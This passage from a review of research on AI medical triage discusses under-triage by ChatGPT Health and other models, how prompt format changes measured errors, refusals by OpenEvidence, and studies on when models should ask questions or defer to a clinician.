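The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across both sets, it under-triaged 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Both 52% and 17% depend on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither is the rate for emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the system handles classic presentations well but fails when the danger comes from how the illness is likely to develop. The results fit this explanation, but two scenarios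 are too few to establish it.

One of the journal's reviewers added that the 16 versions of each vignette hardly changed the outcome, so 960 responses are much weaker evidence than 960 different cases would be. But in the vignettes with two acceptable levels, misleading remarks raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these shifts stayed within the acceptable range.

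The prompt also asked for a confidence percentage, which a developer might hope to use to decide when to hand a case over. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report an average confidence of 79.3% for right recommendations and 76.1% for wrong ones. After they adjusted for how hard each vignette was, confidence no longer predicted whether a recommendation was right, so a confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors.

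ChatGPT Health's one built-in way to hand a user over is a banner that links to a suicide and crisis lifeline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each written with and without test results, for a total of 14 vignettes. In one scenario, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results, which did not make the patient any safer. Only 4 of the 14 vignettes ever triggered the banner. This inconsistency may be the more serious fault, because a handover that depends on irrelevant details cannot reliably protect users.

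### The same cases in other formats

According to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model. The study's prompt was unusual in that it told the system to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. That last instruction removes the column for asking from the cost example.

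Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the format so that they could score every response the same way. They did not test other prompts.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the basic version without misleading remarks or obstacles to care. They compared the original prompt with three alternatives. One kept the original wording but dropped the instructions about how to answer. The other two presented the same facts in a patient's own style, with one asking for a free reply and the other for a single letter. Two language models converted the free replies into levels of urgency.

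| Wording | Reply | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged a far smaller share of emergencies than the 52% reported for ChatGPT Health. All their errors were on the asthma case without test results. But the free replies, which are closest to ordinary use, had the lowest overall score and the most under-triage. These results count against the idea that models triage well once researchers let them answer naturally.

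Fraile Navarro and colleagues had suggested this in an earlier version of their paper, based on 17 scenarios that language models had helped to write. In one experiment, GPT-5.2 sent an asthma patient to the emergency department in 4 of 25 responses when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could reply freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models each got all 25 right in both formats. After the larger test gave results in the opposite direction, the researchers withdrew the general claim.

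### What the free replies recommended

The judges scored every free reply that counted as under-triage in the patient-style test as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours", though the advice was often more urgent. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't test. The scale has no level between 24–48 hours and the emergency department, and the judges were told to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they often rounded same-day advice down.

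When the same models had to choose a letter, they picked the emergency department for this patient in all 12 runs. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that the advice may have changed along with the scoring, because the models wrote a new response for each format. A conditional plan also has a risk, since a patient who stops reading after "see someone today" may book an afternoon appointment.

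Across all 60 vignettes, about 60% of the free replies made the level of urgency depend on something the model hadn't been told, and 37% asked the patient a direct question. These figures are rough because the researchers counted replies by searching for key phrases. In the cost example, such a reply combines asking with a default for patients who can't answer. The test ended before the patient could respond, so it scored only the model's first reply.

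The low rate with the original prompt also needs a caveat, because the six models saw only the basic version of each vignette. Fraile Navarro and colleagues separately ran two models on all 16 versions of each of the two emergencies without test results. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in all 8 versions of the ketoacidosis case without a misleading remark, but in only 1 of the 8 with one. Some models may therefore do much worse when a patient mentions that a friend isn't worried, which real patients presumably often do.

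Doctors also disagree about the right answer for the asthma case. Ramaswamy and colleagues' three doctors judged it an emergency based on asthma guidelines, but the doctor who checked the replication did not think it had to be one. If "within 24–48 hours" were an acceptable answer for asthma, ChatGPT Health's error rate would fall from 52% to 16% (5 errors in 32 responses). It seems hard to argue that the version with raised carbon dioxide can wait. The version without it is more debatable, and every model in the replication usually or always rated it below an emergency when replying freely.

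### A system that sometimes declined

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, one of the tools for doctors from the UpToDate comparison. OpenEvidence under-triaged 8 of the 64 emergency responses (12.5%), all 8 of them without test results. It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases the patient could have monitored at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health did.

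OpenEvidence also declined to give a level in 65 responses, though the prompt demanded one. All 65 were for symptom-only cases that called for home care or a routine appointment, so it never declined in an emergency. Of the 65, 31 were for vignettes with a single right level. By our calculation from the published percentages, 3 of these called for home care and 28 called for seeing a doctor within weeks. OpenEvidence declined about 44% of the 64 symptom-only prompts in the latter group.

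OpenEvidence's accuracy depends on how we count its refusals. It was right in 71.3% of the single-level cases where it gave a level. If we count its 31 refusals as failures, it was right in about 67% of all 480, almost the same as ChatGPT Health's 66%. The two systems differed mainly in which cases they got wrong, and OpenEvidence missed 25 fewer emergencies.

A reply that there isn't enough evidence to judge urgency can be useful to a doctor, who can examine the patient. A patient at home wouldn't know that OpenEvidence had declined only in mild cases, and might reasonably find the refusal either reassuring or alarming. Jia and colleagues recommend treating refusal as its own outcome and assessing its consequences separately.

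Newer chatbots still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. Between 2 and 6 of each model's 150 responses contained no explicit recommendation.

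We can't infer much about such errors from overall accuracy unless we also know the mix of cases. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right 89% of the time, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies. A system that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without missing an emergency. The same system would have scored 13% on ChatGPT Health's single-level vignettes.

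### Deciding when to ask

Unlike these tests, *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) lets a system ask a question and use the answer. It is the source of the incomplete medical questions in AbstentionBench, and it turns exam questions into conversations by hiding most of the patient's record. In one conversation, a 40-year-old woman has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and no energy, and the system must choose a treatment. The hidden part of the record adds that she feels hopeless, has lost weight and drinks wine instead of eating. These details point towards depression, but a system given only the opening might choose a sleeping pill.

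A language model plays the patient and answers by picking out relevant facts from the record. The system under test works in five steps:

1. It writes a first assessment of the patient and notes what information is missing.
2. It judges whether it is confident enough to answer.
3. If it isn't, it asks the patient one question.
4. It adds the reply to what it knows and goes back to step 2.
5. Once it is confident enough, it chooses an answer.

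Step 2 is answer triggering, except that abstaining leads to a question instead of ending the exchange. In the best version, the model explained its reasoning and then rated its confidence on a five-point scale. It did this three times, and the system compared the average rating with a threshold. The written reasons also led to better questions. For example, after noting that the patient hadn't mentioned any liver disease, a model asked about yellowing skin and dark urine.

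Li and colleagues first tried telling models that they could either ask a question or answer. This lowered accuracy by 11.3% on average, compared with answering from the opening facts alone. The models usually asked nothing. When GPT-3.5 did ask, it often repeated itself or asked for things that weren't in the record, and the clutter seems to have made its answers worse. When the researchers removed repeated questions and rewrote the conversation as a paragraph, its accuracy rose above its level without asking.

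With the separate confidence step, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 22.3% higher in relative terms than when it could merely choose to ask. Part of that gain made up for the earlier loss, and the relative gain over not asking at all was 12.1%. Li and colleagues report that their best system closed 51.2% of the accuracy gap between seeing the opening facts and seeing the whole record. The published scores for two models show how much this share varied, with the last column calculated from the others.

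| Questions | Model | Whole record | Opening facts, no questions | May ask | Best version | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama-3-70B | 84.7% | 58.5% | 55.1% | 60.9% | 9% |
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 | 55.8% | 45.6% | 42.2% | 50.2% | 45% |
| Skin diseases | Llama-3-70B | 82.1% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 72.1% | 53% |
| Skin diseases | GPT-3.5 | 82.1% | 53.6% | 45.0% | 59.3% | 20% |

On MedQA, the stronger model could answer far more questions when it had the whole record, but it recovered little of what it was missing by asking its own questions. Both models are now old, and there were only 140 skin cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the order of the columns. In every row, the best version did better than not asking but much worse than having the whole record.

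The simulated patient was also easier to question than a real one. It had access to its full medical record and gave facts in clear sentences, although the record did not support about a tenth of its statements. The system eventually had to give an answer, because MediQ has no option to hand the patient over.

### Decide, ask or defer

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, added that option. A model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer by passing the case to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic cases and revealed 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the evidence in each, making 200 situations. The prompt didn't say how much evidence was hidden. A model that chose to ask then saw a list of the hidden questions and picked one. After getting the answer from the case record, it had to decide or defer.

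The three models behaved very differently. The first three columns of figures cover all 200 situations, and the last covers the 50 in which the model already had all the evidence.

| Model | Decided at once | Asked | Deferred | Asked when no evidence was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

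In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. In the most common disagreement, Qwen responded with a question while the other two gave a diagnosis. A test with only "answer" and "abstain" as options would count Qwen's questions and GPT's deferrals as the same behaviour, although a question keeps the patient talking to the machine and a deferral requires a clinician.

The last column counts requests for information that didn't exist. A system that always asks for more information can delay care as much as one that doesn't answer. These requests are partly a product of the test design, since the models had no indication that the record was complete, and a doctor with the same facts might also ask for more. But Qwen asked in half of these situations and Gemini in 6%, given the same evidence, so the record alone can't explain the difference.

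Qwen's questions were also not clearly better than random ones. In the 105 situations where it asked and evidence remained, Yang and Wu compared the fact it chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time with its own choice and 57.1% with the random fact. Its diagnoses were right 64.8% of the time with its own choice and 66.7% with the random fact. The extra fact seems to have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis but not more accurate.

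For Qwen alone, Yang and Wu also ran the same 200 situations with only two options, to decide or abstain:

| Outcome | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked for evidence that didn't exist | – | 25 |

The third option replaced 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses with a right one or a deferral, but it also lost 43 of the 105 right diagnoses. The total number of wrong diagnoses fell only from 32 to 30, so at least 12 must have been new. Qwen answered less often (coverage fell from 68.5% to 54%), and a larger share of its answers were wrong (selective risk rose from 23% to 28%).

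The three-way version isn't a good choice here, whatever the penalty for errors. If a right diagnosis earns 1 point and every case without a diagnosis scores 0, the three-way version beats the two-way version only when a wrong diagnosis loses more than 13.5 points. At that penalty both versions score far below zero, so it would be better to pass all 200 cases to a clinician, which scores 0. The comparison is a little unfair to the three-way version because it scores deferrals and abstentions the same, although only a deferral gets the patient to a clinician. It also covers only one fairly small model, which could ask for more information only once.

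Yang and Wu's data include the right diagnosis for each case but not the right action. For example, nobody has judged whether a doctor would have wanted more evidence before deciding. The questions were also about diagnosis, and an uncertain diagnosis need not delay a decision about urgency. The diabetic patient may need to go to hospital before anyone is sure what he has.

### From simulated cases to patients

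In a simulated case, the researchers fix the right answer in advance and the case ends with the system's reply. Real patients may ignore good advice, misread it, or go to hospital despite bad advice because they feel worse. An under-triage rate therefore measures how often the system's recommendations are wrong, not how often patients are harmed. Simulations also don't show how long a patient waits for a clinician after a handover, or whether the clinician makes the right decision.

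Ramaswamy and colleagues expect results in real use to be worse than theirs, partly because studies of real users have found that people leave out symptoms and misapply correct advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that real patients can also answer questions. Both effects are plausible, but the second would improve results.

There is very little evidence from practice. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to November 2025 that had tested such tools on actual patients in primary care, such as general practice. They found four, all of tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, not language models. No study assessed adverse events systematically or followed patients over a longer period, so the absence of reported serious harm is only weak evidence that the tools are safe.

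The four studies still show that outcomes can differ widely from what the advice would suggest. In Finland, a symptom checker gave less urgent advice than a nurse in 151 of 877 cases, but researchers who individually reviewed 21 critical assessments found that no patient's safety had suffered. In the United States, 53% of the patients whom a COVID-19 tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. If patients treated a chatbot's advice the same way, many emergencies would go untreated even if its triage were perfect.

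Some studies look at what patients do next. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Cheng, 2026) summarises one by Cotte and colleagues, who compared patients' intentions and the care they actually sought after using a symptom-assessment tool. Patients were less uncertain afterwards and used health services more appropriately. Appropriate use of services is closer to a health outcome than a score on vignettes, but it doesn't measure whether anyone recovered sooner or avoided a complication.
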